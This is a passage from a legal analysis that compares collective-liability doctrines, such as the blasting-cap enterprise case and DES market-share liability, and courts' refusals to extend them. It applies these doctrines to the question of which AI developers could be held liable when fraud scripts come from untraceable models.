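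Open agreements about safety are harder to classify. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. An agreement to take precautions is not a plan to neglect them. If one company later broke its promise, that would be evidence against that company but weak evidence against the other fifteen. The case for concerted action would be stronger if companies used a shared standard to settle on a level of testing that they knew was inadequate.

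### Six makers of blasting caps

Between 1955 and 1959, thirteen children in ten American states found blasting caps, the small detonators for dynamite, and were injured when the caps exploded. The explosions often destroyed the markings that would have identified the maker. The children sued six manufacturers, which made up nearly the whole American industry, and their trade association, the Institute of Makers of Explosives.

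The children alleged that the companies knew of the danger from accident statistics the association collected. According to figures the plaintiffs submitted, the companies knew of between 86 and 137 such accidents a year. The children also alleged that the companies had jointly considered putting a warning on each cap, decided against it and lobbied against laws that would have required one.

In *Hall v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Co., Inc* (1972), Judge Weinstein of the federal trial court for the Eastern District of New York refused to dismiss the children's claims. He held that plaintiffs could prove joint control of a risk in any of three ways: an explicit agreement about safety, parallel conduct that implied an agreement, or independent adherence to an industry-wide standard. The third goes well beyond concerted action. Weinstein accepted that a common standard would not always justify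 joint liability, but thought it could where nobody could identify the maker.

He also described a route that treated the industry as an enterprise. For this, the children would have to prove that the companies jointly knew of the risk and were jointly able to reduce it. On either route, the children had to show that each cap had probably been made by one of the named companies. The burden of proof would then pass to the companies if each had breached its duty in a similar way at about the same time.

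This test is looser than one that requires everyone who might be responsible to be sued. The companies objected that some caps might have come from Canada or from firms that no longer existed, and Weinstein answered that a probability above 50 per cent that one of the defendants had made the cap was enough. In the four-supplier market, the two largest suppliers together hold 70 per cent, so suing them would satisfy this part of the test. But if there is a 50 per cent chance that a human wrote the script, the pensioner would fail even if she sued all four.

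The decision has two limits. Weinstein was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he decided only whether the children might succeed if they proved what they alleged. In the companion case, where the families knew who had made each cap, he dismissed their claims against the company that had not made it. The same reasoning would have stopped the families in *Garcia* and *Raine* from suing other chatbot companies.

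Weinstein also warned against applying the theory too widely. Liability that was fair for "an industry of five or ten producers" might be "manifestly unreasonable" for thousands of small ones. The *Sindell* court relied on that warning when it refused to apply the theory to some 200 DES makers. The court also noted that those makers had not delegated safety work to a trade association, and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had largely shaped their testing and warnings. It thought it would be unfair to make a company pay for harm caused by another's drug because the company had followed standards that the government suggested or required.

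### Whether frontier developers are like the blasting-cap makers

The companies that train the most capable AI models resemble the blasting-cap industry more closely than the DES makers did. There are few of them, and some already work together on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of advanced models, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members have since agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. General-purpose models also don't need federal approval, as drugs do from the FDA, so developers have less basis for arguing that the government set their standards.

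But a shared industry body does not prove joint control. *Hall* lists what a court would need to examine, including the association's membership, decision-making procedures, collection of accident reports, safety programme and lobbying. The blasting-cap makers had allegedly decided together to omit the warnings, whereas frontier developers generally make their own decisions about testing and release. A forum that circulates research also has much less control over members' products than an association that decides how every member labels them. A plaintiff would have a stronger case if members had jointly considered a particular safeguard and rejected it.

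One worry is that this would punish developers for cooperating. A company might decide it is safer to learn less about its competitors' accidents and stay out of any joint safety body. Weinstein answered that courts review an industry's safety practices whether or not it is organised, so liability is not a penalty for forming an association. This only partly resolves the worry, because a company's lawyers would know that an association's minutes and accident reports would be among the plaintiff's best evidence.

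Open weights weaken the comparison, because untraceable cases will disproportionately involve models that no provider hosts. Suppose six developers that host their models and share a safety body account for 80 per cent of all AI use, but only 40 per cent of untraceable fraud scripts. A victim who sued all six would fail to show that one of them was probably responsible, despite their large share of the market. Industry-wide liability would fit these developers best in cases involving hosted models, where victims need it least because the source can more often be traced.

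A plaintiff could add the developers of open models to the group, but some may be abroad and have no part in the shared safety work. Moonshot and Zhipu, for example, were not among the founders of the Frontier Model Forum or the two companies that joined in 2024. The plaintiff would find it difficult to show that they and the American companies jointly controlled anything. Many other people fine-tune and merge open models, and they resemble the thousands of small producers that worried Weinstein much more than the developers do.

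The size of this larger group depends on what the plaintiff says went wrong. If a fraudster used published weights unchanged, the relevant producers are the original developers, who could have tested the model and added safeguards before releasing it. There may be few enough of them for the theory to remain workable. If the harmful ability came from later training by strangers, the plaintiff would have to include those strangers or show that the original developers should have prevented that training.

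## Market-share liability in the DES cases

Requiring each defendant to prove that it did not cause the harm may be fair with two hunters, and perhaps with six makers of blasting caps, but it is harder to justify in the DES cases, where hundreds of companies could have been responsible. Between 1980 and 1989, the highest courts of California, Wisconsin, Washington and New York all let women injured by the drug sue companies that had made it, without proving whose pills their mothers had taken. The best known of the resulting rules is market-share liability.

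The courts disagreed about how many makers a plaintiff must sue, who bears the shares of makers missing from the suit, and whether a company can avoid liability by proving that it did not make the pills that caused the injury. A court would face the same choices if the pensioner sued all four suppliers of AI models.

### Why nobody could trace the pills

British researchers created DES in the late 1930s and never patented it. It had many of the effects of natural oestrogen at a fraction of the cost, and patients could swallow it instead of having painful injections. According to the Washington Supreme Court in *Martin v. Abbott Laboratories* (1984), the FDA approved DES in 1941 for menopausal symptoms and a few other conditions, and in 1947 for preventing miscarriage. Only a few companies ran their own experiments on the new use, and none of those tested the drug on pregnant animals. In 1952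 the FDA stopped treating DES as a new drug, so companies that entered the market later did not have to apply for approval.

The Supreme Court of California cited estimates that between 1.5 and 3 million women took DES while pregnant. The cancer takes at least 10 or 12 years to appear, and doctors did not publish a study linking an outbreak among young women to the drug their mothers had taken until 1971. The FDA then required labels warning against using DES to prevent miscarriage. An estimated 0.1 to 0.4 per cent of exposed daughters developed the cancer. Many more had adenosis, a precancerous growth that doctors had to check twice a year.

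By then it was usually too late to find out who had made a particular pill. Every company used the same formula, and pharmacists often filled a prescription with whatever DES they had in stock, even if the doctor had named a brand. Some companies also supplied their competitors. Estimates of the number of makers range from 200 to 300, and companies entered and left the market over 24 years. In the Wisconsin case, the defendants produced evidence that at least 120 companies had sold the 25-milligram size in 1957 and 1958 alone. The plaintiff's mother remembered only a little white pill, smaller than an aspirin, and she wasn't certain of that.

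### California's threshold

Surgeons had removed a malignant bladder tumour from Judith Sindell, and she needed constant monitoring for adenosis. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California voted four to three to let her claim proceed. She had to sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each maker would then owe a percentage of her damages equal to its share of DES sales for preventing miscarriage, unless it proved that it had not made the pills her mother took. Proving this is called exculpation, and one company had already done it by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

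The court imposed the threshold because there were some 200 makers, and the five left in the appeal might all have been innocent. Sindell said that Eli Lilly and five or six others had made 90 per cent of the drug. If she proved that and sued them all, there would be only a 10 per cent chance that the company responsible was missing from the case. A law review article had proposed a minimum of 75 to 80 per cent of the market, but the court declined to set a number.

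In *Murphy v. E. R. Squibb & Sons, Inc* (1985), the California Supreme Court held that a 10 per cent market share was too small for market-share liability. Christine Murphy had relied on the share of a single maker, Squibb, allegedly the second-largest seller in the country. The court reasoned that there was a 90 per cent chance that another company had made the pills. Justice Kaus dissented, arguing that if a company pays only for its own share, the number of other defendants makes no difference to it, and Squibb would owe 10 per cent of the damages either way.

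Kaus was assuming that liability was several, which *Sindell* had not clearly settled. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court unanimously held that it was, so no maker owes more than its own share. The plaintiff had argued that a threshold would be pointless unless the makers in court covered the whole loss. The court answered that the threshold was meant to make shifting the burden of proof less unjust. It also rejected a compromise that would have scaled up the shares of the makers in court until the plaintiff was fully paid.

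*Brown* makes Kaus's objection look stronger. Shifting the burden of proof is much less serious when a company can owe only 10 per cent of the damages than when it might owe all of them. Yet a woman who can find only one small surviving maker still gets nothing.

The California Supreme Court also ruled out fraud claims under this theory. Fraud depends on what a particular company knew and intended, and its market share is not evidence of either.

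### Wisconsin and Washington

Therese Collins was 17 when surgeons removed her uterus and part of her vagina, and her bladder stopped working afterwards. In *Collins v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1984), the Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that she deserved a remedy. It divided liability according to the risk each company had contributed, rejecting market share as the measure because few reliable sales records survived.

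Under this rule, a plaintiff can sue just one maker and recover full damages from it. If there are several defendants, the jury assigns each a percentage of the liability. Market share is one factor, if it can be established. The jury can also consider whether the company tested DES for use in pregnancy, helped to win FDA approval, led the market or followed others, warned of the dangers, kept selling after it should have known of them, or did anything to reduce the risk. A company can still avoid liability by proving that its DES could not have reached the plaintiff's mother.

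This is the most flexible of the rules. It would let a jury distinguish between two AI developers with equal sales if only one had tested its model properly, which a pure market-share rule cannot do. But its results are unpredictable, since two juries could divide the same loss quite differently.

In *Martin*, Washington also let the plaintiff begin with a single defendant, but it replaced the jury's broad judgement with a formula. The court first removes every maker that can clear itself, then presumes that the rest have equal market shares totalling 100 per cent. A maker that proves its actual share pays only that share, and the makers that cannot prove theirs divide the remainder.

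Exculpation can remove most of the defendants from a case. Rita Martin's mother knew that she had taken 100-milligram doses, and the trial judge dismissed Eli Lilly, Abbott, Upjohn and several others because they had not sold DES in that dose or form. The judge also dismissed Squibb because Martin's mother had paid $2.25 for 20 tablets, less than Squibb's wholesale price of $3.20, and the pharmacist did not sell drugs at a loss. Only two drug companies remained. The Washington Supreme Court restored the claim against a third, Raway, because industry catalogues listed its 100-milligram tablets, even though its director swore that it had never distributed the drug.

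### New York's national market

Nearly 500 DES cases were pending in New York when the state's highest court took up the question. The legislature had also given women who had missed the deadline to sue one year to file, and about 800 cases were expected under that law. The court wanted a rule that judges could apply to all of these cases without starting over each time.

The New York Court of Appeals' *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1989) set each company's share of liability by its nationwide sales and made that liability several only. Unlike the other three courts, it also held that a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy was liable even if it could prove that it had not made the plaintiff's pills. A company could avoid liability only by showing that it had never been in that market.

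### One injury under the four rules

Suppose a woman's damages are $1 million. Maker A had 40 per cent of the market, B had 20 per cent and C had 10 per cent. The makers of the other 30 per cent have disappeared, so she sues A, B and C. Suppose also that the shares are the same in every market a court might choose, and that a California court would accept 70 per cent as a substantial share of the market. It seems likely that a court would accept this, but no decision described here settles the point.

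| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | She receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $400,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| New York | $400,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Wisconsin, if the jury goes by sales alone | $571,000 | $286,000 | $143,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Washington, if all three prove their shares | $400,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Washington, if none does | $333,000 | $333,000 | $333,000 | $1,000,000 |
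| Washington, if only B and C do | $700,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

The Wisconsin line follows the natural reading of *Collins*, in which the jury's percentages cover only the makers in court and add up to 100. The defendants therefore bear the absent makers' 30 per cent share, whereas in California and New York the plaintiff bears it.

In Washington, the result depends on which defendants still have sales records. A does best if no defendant proves its market share, because A then pays a third of the damages instead of 40 per cent. But C then owes $333,000 instead of $100,000, so it will search hard for its records. Once C proves its 10 per cent, A and B split the remaining 90 per cent and owe $450,000 each, which gives B a good reason to prove its 20 per cent. A then owes $700,000, although its market share is only 40 per cent. If A also proves its share, it owes $400,000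 and the plaintiff is $300,000 short again.

A could also reduce its liability by proving how much the missing makers sold. Under the Washington Supreme Court's decision in *George v. Parke-Davis* (1987), if A shows that a bankrupt company had the other 30 per cent of the market, the court counts that share, A owes 40 per cent and the plaintiff bears the loss of the 30 per cent. Naming the bankrupt company is not enough, because otherwise defendants could name one defunct competitor after another, each with a presumed equal share that nobody would pay.

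Washington had rejected California's rule partly because it seemed to inflate liability. *Martin* gives the example of a defendant with 20 per cent of a market, in a case where the defendants together have 60 per cent. If they had to cover the whole loss, this defendant would pay a third of it, or 67 per cent more than its share. *Brown* later showed that California did not require this. Washington's own formula can inflate liability more, since A pays 75 per cent more than its share if it alone has no records. The defence of the formula is that A can avoid this by proving its sales, but a company that threw its records away decades before anyone sued would struggle to do so.

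Now suppose C proves that its pills were red and the plaintiff's mother took white ones. C still pays $100,000 in New York but pays nothing in the other three states. A Wisconsin jury dividing liability by sales alone would then assign about $667,000 to A and about $333,000 to B.

California's rule is less clear here. If the court keeps the original market, A and B still owe $400,000 and $200,000, and the plaintiff's total falls to $600,000. But the *Sindell* court referred to the DES that the mother might have taken, which no longer includes C's. On that reading, A has 40 of the remaining 90 percentage points and owes about $444,000, while B owes about $222,000. Washington defines the market by type of pill as well as by place and date, so A and B would owe these higher amounts there if they could prove their shares. If neither could, they would owe $500,000 each.

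### Matching liability to harm over many cases

The Supreme Court of California reasoned that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm it had caused. On that reasoning, it is fair to make C pay $100,000 even though there is a 90 per cent chance that it had nothing to do with the injury.

Suppose 100 women each suffer $1 million of harm from DES, and company A's pills caused 40 of the injuries. With perfect records, A would pay those 40 women in full, or $40 million. Without records, it pays 40 per cent of each woman's damages, which is also $40 million. Companies pay for injuries they did not cause, but each pays the same total as it would with perfect records.

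The court also reasoned that, between an innocent woman and a careless company, the company should bear the loss. It added that drug companies could insure against such losses and spread the cost among their customers, and that the prospect of paying would encourage them to make safer products. These reasons support making the industry pay something, but only the matching argument explains how much each company should pay.

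Justice Richardson, writing for the three dissenters, thought the majority had abandoned the requirement of causation. He argued that the companies could no more disprove their involvement than the plaintiff could prove it, so shifting the burden of proof to them guaranteed that she would win on that issue. Richardson accepted that sales figures could help show that a particular company had probably made the pills, but he objected to using them to hold several companies liable when at most one of them might be responsible.

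Richardson also thought the rule treated DES plaintiffs better than everyone else. Someone hit by a known driver may recover nothing if the driver has no money. A DES plaintiff who could not identify the maker of the pills could choose defendants from a whole industry, and the companies within reach of California's courts might have to pay for all the others. The majority replied that each maker's liability would be about equal to the damage its own DES had done. *Brown* ensured this eight years later, which also removed much of the advantage that worried Richardson. In the example, the plaintiff loses $300,000 because some makers have disappeared, much as an accident victim does when the driver is bankrupt.

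The rest of the dissent was about policy. Richardson feared that companies would hold back useful drugs if they could be sued a generation later over products the FDA had approved, and objected that a defendant's wealth has no bearing on its fault. He wanted the legislature to handle the problem and pointed to a pending bill that would pay for screening and education. The majority answered that screening would not compensate women who were already injured, and saw no reason to move the cost from drug companies to taxpayers.

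Richardson's objection to charging a company that is probably innocent is the hardest to answer, because the argument that each company's payments match the harm it caused depends on there being many cases. If only one woman is ever injured, C pays $100,000 for an injury it probably did not cause, and that payment matches only the harm C could be expected to cause on average. Payments would roughly match actual harm across thousands of similar AI fraud scripts, but not in a single catastrophic accident.

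The totals are also accurate only if the pills carry similar risks, the women who sue are representative of those injured, and the courts determine market shares correctly. The identical formula of DES pills largely satisfied the first condition, despite varying doses, but the market shares were much harder to determine.

### Years of argument over the shares

The companies in *Sindell* had warned that no usable sales figures existed. DES also had uses unrelated to miscarriage, and nobody could say which years and which area should define the market. The majority left these problems for trial. In 1984 the Wisconsin Supreme Court, facing the same problems, called defining the market and dividing it fairly "a near impossible task". It did not want every case to include a second, smaller trial about sales in the 1950s.

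California produced market-share figures only after what the New York Court of Appeals described as years of litigation. The parties first tried to use smaller areas and then settled on the national market. In 1988, eight years after *Sindell*, the California cases were still at the stage of pretrial rulings. There were at least 69 cases, and a typical complaint named 170 or more companies. The national figures were available by 1989, when New York relied on California's experience.

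Washington took the opposite approach in *George*, where the plaintiff's mother had bought DES at one pharmacy in Idaho. The court held that this pharmacy was the relevant market. That market makes sense if the aim is to identify who probably made the pills, but a pharmacy's purchasing records from decades earlier tend to be missing. The court therefore allowed county, state or national figures where a judge found them a good enough approximation. It preferred to count pills of the right dose, but would accept total milligrams or revenue if those were the only reliable records. If the evidence was still too weak, the presumption of equal shares would apply.

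Market shares are most relevant when the market is small and local, but sales records are best for the national market. Suppose a manufacturer sold 40 per cent of the country's DES but only 5 per cent of New York's. Under the national rule, it pays $400,000 towards each $1 million injury in New York, eight times what its local share would require. If every state used the same national figures, the manufacturer would pay too little in the states where its share was highest, and the errors would roughly cancel out. But some states refused to let women recover without identifying the maker, so the errors might not have cancelled.

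### Paying for the risk to the public

The New York court admitted that, because of this problem, its rule could not rest on the matching argument, at least within New York. It reasoned instead that each company had put the public at risk by selling DES for use in pregnancy, and that national sales were a fair measure of how much risk each had created. A company's liability would depend on that overall blame rather than on the chance that it had injured the plaintiff.

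The court barred exculpation because it held each company liable for the danger it had created across the country. A company was no less to blame for that danger if a particular plaintiff's mother had taken someone else's pills. The majority called it a "windfall" for a company to escape liability just because it had made a more recognisable pill or sold only to certain shops.

Courts in Wisconsin and Washington had also relied on risk to the public, but only as a reason to move the burden of proof onto companies, which could still clear themselves. The New York court made creating that risk the basis of liability itself.

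Judge Mollen agreed with the use of a national market but dissented on exculpation. In two of the cases before the court, mothers remembered taking hard, round tablets, whereas Upjohn's product was a soft capsule filled with liquid. Rexall had sold its DES only through Rexall drugstores, and the mothers in one of those cases had bought theirs elsewhere. Mollen would have dismissed the claims against both companies where the evidence cleared them. He argued that nobody should pay for an injury they could not have caused, and that no other court that had adopted a form of collective liability for DES had abandoned this basic principle. He thought the majority had in effect made the companies liable for acting together, without requiring proof that they had agreed to.

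Mollen also wanted the remaining companies to be jointly and severally liable, so that the plaintiff would receive all her damages. In the example, C would escape liability because its pills were red, and the plaintiff could collect the full $1 million from B, which had only 20 per cent of the market.

The majority replied that this would make liability a matter of luck. A large company could escape many claims because its pill had a memorable shape, while a small one with an ordinary white tablet could owe full damages for every DES injury in the state. This is a strong objection to joint and several liability but a much weaker one to exculpation, because a court can let companies clear themselves and still limit the liability of the rest to their own shares, as California does.

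In its argument about the windfall, the majority also overlooks that the maker of a recognisable product can pay for more harm than it caused. Suppose again that 100 women each suffer $1 million of harm, and C's red pills caused 10 of the injuries. Those 10 women know whose pills their mothers took. New York lets them sue C under the ordinary rules, so C pays them $10 million. The other 90 know that their mothers did not take red pills, but C still owes each of them 10 per cent of her damages. That adds $9 million and brings C's total to $19 million, although its pills caused only $10 million of harm.

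With exculpation, C would pay $10 million, exactly the harm it caused. The other makers would also pay the right amounts, as long as the court left C out of the market when it calculated their shares for the other 90 women. A would then owe 40/90 of $90 million, or $40 million. If the court kept A's share at 40 per cent, A would pay only $36 million.

New York's ban on exculpation has practical advantages. It spares judges hundreds of disputes over poorly remembered tablets, and it stops companies from escaping liability because of memories too vague to identify another manufacturer. The court stressed that DES was a "singular case", which suggests that it did not expect the rule to apply widely.

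For AI, though, the ban would penalise the wrong companies. A provider with complete logs would be in C's position. It would pay all the losses from fraud scripts it could trace to its model, plus a market share of the losses from scripts it could prove its model had not written.

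## Why most courts and some legislatures refused market-share liability

Most American courts did not follow California, Wisconsin, Washington and New York. Between 1984 and 1998, the highest courts of Missouri, Iowa, Illinois, Rhode Island and Ohio refused to let DES plaintiffs recover without showing who had made the drug. Other courts refused to extend market-share liability to vaccines, asbestos, lead paint and handguns, and several legislatures have restricted or banned it.

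Legal scholars were more receptive to market-share liability than courts were. *An Examination of the Legal and Ethical Public Policy Consideration*, a 1991 article that opposes the rule, acknowledges that most legal commentary supported it.

Reed Smith's *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability* surveys refusals across all 50 states. Defence lawyers wrote it and plainly welcome the trend, yet even they report no ruling either way in eleven states. Many of the refusals they list came from federal judges, who have to predict what a state's own courts would decide and are reluctant to predict that those courts would adopt a new rule. The survey is therefore good evidence that market-share liability rarely succeeds, but weaker evidence that most states have examined and rejected it.

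### Paying for an injury that another company caused

The Missouri plaintiffs sued thirteen companies, which they said had sold all or nearly all of the DES in the state. The companies produced unchallenged evidence that 151 firms had made the drug at the time. In *Zafft v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court of Missouri ruled for the companies. It held that a plaintiff must prove at least "some nexus between wrongdoing and injury", and added that Missouri law does not guarantee relief to everyone who deserves it.

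Linda Mulcahy's mother took DES in 1949 but could not remember which pharmacy had supplied it. Mulcahy sued 25 companies, only three of which had sold the drug in her mother's town. The Supreme Court of Iowa, in *Mulcahy v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1986), called the market-share rules a "court-constructed insurance plan" that made companies pay for injuries their products might not have caused. It also quoted the maxim that "negligence in the air" is not enough, meaning that a company owes damages only to the people its carelessness hurt, even if it was careless towards the whole public.

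The Rhode Island Supreme Court also rejected market-share liability in *Gorman v. Abbott Laboratories* (1991). In a short order with almost no reasoning, it held that a plaintiff must identify the specific defendant responsible. The Ohio Supreme Court refused by four votes to three in *Sutowski v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1998), and also objected to what it called "industry-wide insurance".

The insurance complaint is more convincing against some versions of the rule than others. A lower court in Illinois had adopted Washington's formula, under which companies that cannot prove their sales split the rest of the loss. Two small makers, Boyle and Massengill, pointed out that a company without records could end up paying half the damages or more, even though it had never sold half of the country's DES. The Illinois Supreme Court, in *Smith v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1990), agreed that this would turn companies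 into insurers of each other's products. But in California and New York, no company owes more than its own share of the market. Justice Clark, who dissented in part, also rejected Washington's formula but would have adopted New York's rule.

These courts did not object to every relaxation of proof. The Iowa court left open whether it would relax the rule if a mother had bought her DES at a pharmacy that stocked only two brands. Ohio had already shifted the burden of proof in the case of a worker hurt in a chemical explosion, where only two suppliers could have sold the chemical to the employer. In both situations the plaintiff can show that one of the defendants caused the injury, as Summers could with the two hunters, but a DES plaintiff usually cannot show this.

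Justice Douglas, dissenting in Ohio, accused the majority of misdescribing market-share liability. He argued that a DES plaintiff still has to prove that the drug injured her, so the rule relaxes only the requirement to identify the maker. The correction is fair, but the majority's main worry remains, because identifying the maker is what connects a particular company to the plaintiff's injury.

### Missing companies and missing records

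Sandra Smith, the Illinois plaintiff, knew the colour, size and dose of her mother's pills. The Chicago clinic that dispensed them had labelled its drugs by number, and these were "Tab 98". Smith sued 138 companies. According to an Eli Lilly employee, 81 companies had sold DES in tablets of that strength in 1952 and 1953, and Smith had not sued 63 of them. Twelve defendants then cleared themselves, and only eight remained. The court thought the responsible company was probably not among those eight, so dividing the damages among them would be speculation.

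Counting companies probably exaggerates this problem. If all 81 were equally likely to have made the pills, the chance that Smith had sued the right one would be only 22 per cent. But Eli Lilly was among the eight, and the plaintiff in *Sindell* had said that Lilly and five or six others made 90 per cent of the country's DES. If that was even roughly true, the 63 missing companies may have had only a small share of the market between them.

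The Illinois court's argument about sales figures was stronger. The courts that adopted the rule did so before anyone had tried to prove market shares, but Illinois could learn from California's experience. A trial judge in Los Angeles had spent more than four weeks examining the DES market and concluded, "That data doesn't exist." The Illinois court expected that juries would produce arbitrary percentages and that the process could cost about as much as the damages.

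It also worried that plaintiffs would have a reason not to find out who had made their pills. In the earlier example, a woman with $1 million in damages recovers $700,000 from three makers under California's rule. She may get nothing if she discovers that a bankrupt company made her pills, but she can collect the full $1 million if the maker is solvent. Several liability therefore gives many plaintiffs a good reason to keep looking. For plaintiffs without that incentive, *The Application of a Due Diligence Requirement to Market Share Theory* proposes that courts require a diligent search before allowing them to use the rule.

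Smith's side argued that liability would encourage companies to keep better records. The court replied that DES makers did identify their drugs at the factory, and that wholesalers and pharmacies later mixed them up. This reply is reasonable for pills, but it is a poor answer to Lior's version of the argument, which concerns AI companies, because a company that hosts its own model does not send it through intermediaries who could mix it up with others.

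The Missouri court feared that market-share liability would do little to encourage safer products, since every company would face liability whatever it did. This objection is more serious than it first looks. Suppose ten makers have equal sales, and each causes 10 untraceable injuries of $1 million. The total is $100 million, and each maker pays a tenth of it, or $10 million. One maker then improves its product and prevents five of its injuries. The total falls to $95 million and each maker's share to $9.5 million, so the careful maker saves only $500,000 by preventing $5 million of harm. The other nine companies get the rest of the saving. If records had traced every injury to its maker, the careful maker would have saved the whole $5 million.

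Under market-share liability, a company with a tenth of the market has only a tenth of the normal incentive to be careful. That is still better than the ordinary rule, under which it pays nothing for untraceable harm. Wisconsin's approach would strengthen the incentive, because juries there can assign a careful company a smaller percentage of the damages.

### Vaccines and the fear of losing suppliers

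Deanna Marrero was almost two when she had a combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus in 1972. Within a day she was in extreme pain, and she later lost her speech and movement. Her parents did not learn of a possible link to the vaccine until 1984. Her doctor had kept no record of the brand, so the family sued five of the six companies that made the vaccine at the time.

In *Shackil v. Lederle Laboratories* (1989), the Supreme Court of New Jersey assumed for the appeal that the vaccine was defective and had injured the plaintiff. It did not base its refusal to adopt market-share liability on differences between the brands. Eli Lilly's vaccine was made by a different process and seemed safer, but doctors had used the other brands interchangeably. A study of four makers' vaccines had found no significant difference in the rates of more serious reactions.

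The court refused to apply market-share liability because it feared for the supply of vaccines. The reported rate of whooping cough had fallen by 99 per cent between 1943 and 1976. But by the time of the case only two companies were still willing to make the combined vaccine, down from five in 1984. The price of a dose had risen from 11 cents in 1984 to $11.40 in 1986, of which $8 went on insurance. Congress had also set up a compensation scheme for children injured by vaccines, which made it easier for the court to reject the family's claim.

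Those alarming figures describe what happened under the ordinary rules of proof. If each maker owed only its own share, market-share liability would add the claims that fail for lack of records, and all the makers together would pay no more than if every doctor had written down the brand. So the court's reasoning is an argument against making vaccine companies pay for rare injuries, even when the victim knows who made the vaccine. A judge came close to admitting this in a separate opinion in *Shackil v. Lederle Laboratories*, describing the case as mainly about "the social utility of childhood vaccines".

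A California appeal court had refused a polio vaccine claim in 1983, partly for a different reason. The DES makers had all sold a drug with the same defect, but the polio plaintiffs blamed a faulty batch from one unknown maker, and nobody suggested that the other makers' vaccines had the same fault. Most of the vaccine makers had therefore done nothing wrong, which made the case much easier than *Shackil*.

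### Products with unequal risks

Sales are a fair measure of responsibility only if every unit carries about the same risk. Asbestos products vary in risk because some contain much more asbestos than others. This is one reason Ohio's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to them in 1987. Another reason was that Johns-Manville, the largest supplier, had gone bankrupt.

Suppose two companies each have half of a market, but one company's product is three times as dangerous. Of 100 injuries, the more dangerous product causes 75 and the safer one 25. If a court divides liability by sales, each company pays for 50, so the safer company pays twice what it should.

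One solution is to weight each company's sales by the risk of its product. *Beyond Market Share Liability* (Rostron, 2004) criticised courts for insisting on perfectly interchangeable products and proposed proportional shares for products whose risks differ. The lower court in *Shackil* had tried something similar by letting each vaccine maker reduce its share if it proved a lower risk. In the example, weighting would produce the correct shares of 75 and 25 per cent. However, someone must measure the relative risks, and a federal judge in a Georgia asbestos case thought that no court could make the adjustment.

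Lead paint raised the same problem and added uncertainty about timing. In *Santiago v. Sherwin Williams* (1993), a federal appeals court applying Massachusetts law rejected a claim by a young woman whose childhood home had layers of paint dating from 1917 to 1970. She could not show when the harmful layers were applied, and some of the companies had not sold lead pigment throughout those years. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania also refused market-share liability in *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Ass'n, Inc* (1997). FindLaw's *Products Liability Report* (1999) explains that the court relied on the fact that lead pigment came in many chemical formulations with different levels of toxicity.

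St. Louis tried to avoid these rulings by suing paint companies for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. In *City of St. Louis v. Benjamin Moore & Company*, the city sought the cost of removing lead paint from private homes. It could list the homes it had treated but not the companies whose paint it had found there. Missouri's highest court rejected the claim 4–3, according to the ABA Journal's *St. Louis Lead-Paint Suit Fails*, and repeated its view from the DES case that market-share liability is "unfair, unworkable, and contrary to Missouri law".

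Even New York, which had adopted the most radical of the DES rules, refused to apply that rule to handguns. Relatives of people killed with guns sued the manufacturers, claiming that they marketed handguns in ways that supplied criminals. In 2001 the state's highest court held that the manufacturers owed these plaintiffs no duty of care in marketing guns, and it also rejected market-share liability. Guns differ from one another, and investigators can often identify the maker. More importantly, each company had marketed its guns in its own way, so its market share was a poor measure of how much its carelessness had added to the danger.

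The trial judge also miscalculated the damages. Only one victim had won damages, a man shot with a .25 calibre pistol that the police never found. The judge set each company's liability by its share of the market for such pistols, which was 6.03 per cent for Beretta. He estimated that careless marketing increased the risk by only 33 per cent, but calculated damages as if the figure were 100 per cent. On a loss of $1 million, Beretta would pay $60,300 by his method and about $20,000 if he had reduced the damages to match the added risk. The pensioner's case would need the same correction, because a human might have written the fraud script.

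Reed Smith reports two recent refusals in cases further removed from traditional products. In *Zeitlin v. Palumbo* (2021), a federal court in New York refused to apply the rule to robocalls, which are perhaps the closest match in these cases to a scripted call from an unknown AI model. In *Martinez v. Kraft Heinz* (2026), a federal court in Pennsylvania refused to apply it to ultra-processed food. The foods were not interchangeable, and there were so many products on the market that a plaintiff could hardly sue the makers of most of them.

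### What legislatures did

The Iowa court said that only the legislature could properly decide whether an industry should pay for untraceable injuries, by what procedure, and how much each company should owe. It noted that the courts that had addressed the last question disagreed. The Ohio majority likewise left the policy to the legislature, and relied on a state law that already required proof that the defendant's product had caused the harm.

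Justice Clark had a good reply to this in Illinois. He pointed out that judges had created the causation rule, and that the Illinois court had changed other old tort rules without waiting for the legislature. It had made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and it had ended the rule that plaintiffs who were partly at fault could recover nothing.

Most legislatures that acted on market-share liability prohibited it. The Ohio Revised Code (2007) bars holding a manufacturer liable on a market-share, enterprise or industry-wide theory. Georgia passed a similar ban, and a federal court there held in 2015 that a plaintiff could not avoid it by suing only the shops that had sold the product.

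Alabama's legislature ruled out market-share liability less directly, through a law aimed mainly at claims against the original maker of a drug for injuries from another company's generic copy. The law requires a plaintiff to prove that the defendant designed, made, sold or leased the particular product that caused the injury, "and not a similar or equivalent product".

Wisconsin's legislature was responding to *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court extended its DES rule to white lead pigment, although the pigment makers had not all used the same formula. Its law overruled the decision by name. According to Reed Smith, the law still allows a narrow claim, but only when the plaintiff has no other viable defendant. The products must be chemically and physically identical and have no distinctive labelling or other features. The manufacturers must have sold them in the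 plaintiff's area, and the plaintiff must sue companies with at least 80 per cent of the market.

The 80 per cent requirement alone would defeat many claims. The woman in the earlier example, who could find makers of only 70 per cent of the DES, would recover nothing. Under *Collins*, Wisconsin's original rule, she could have sued a single company and recovered all her damages.

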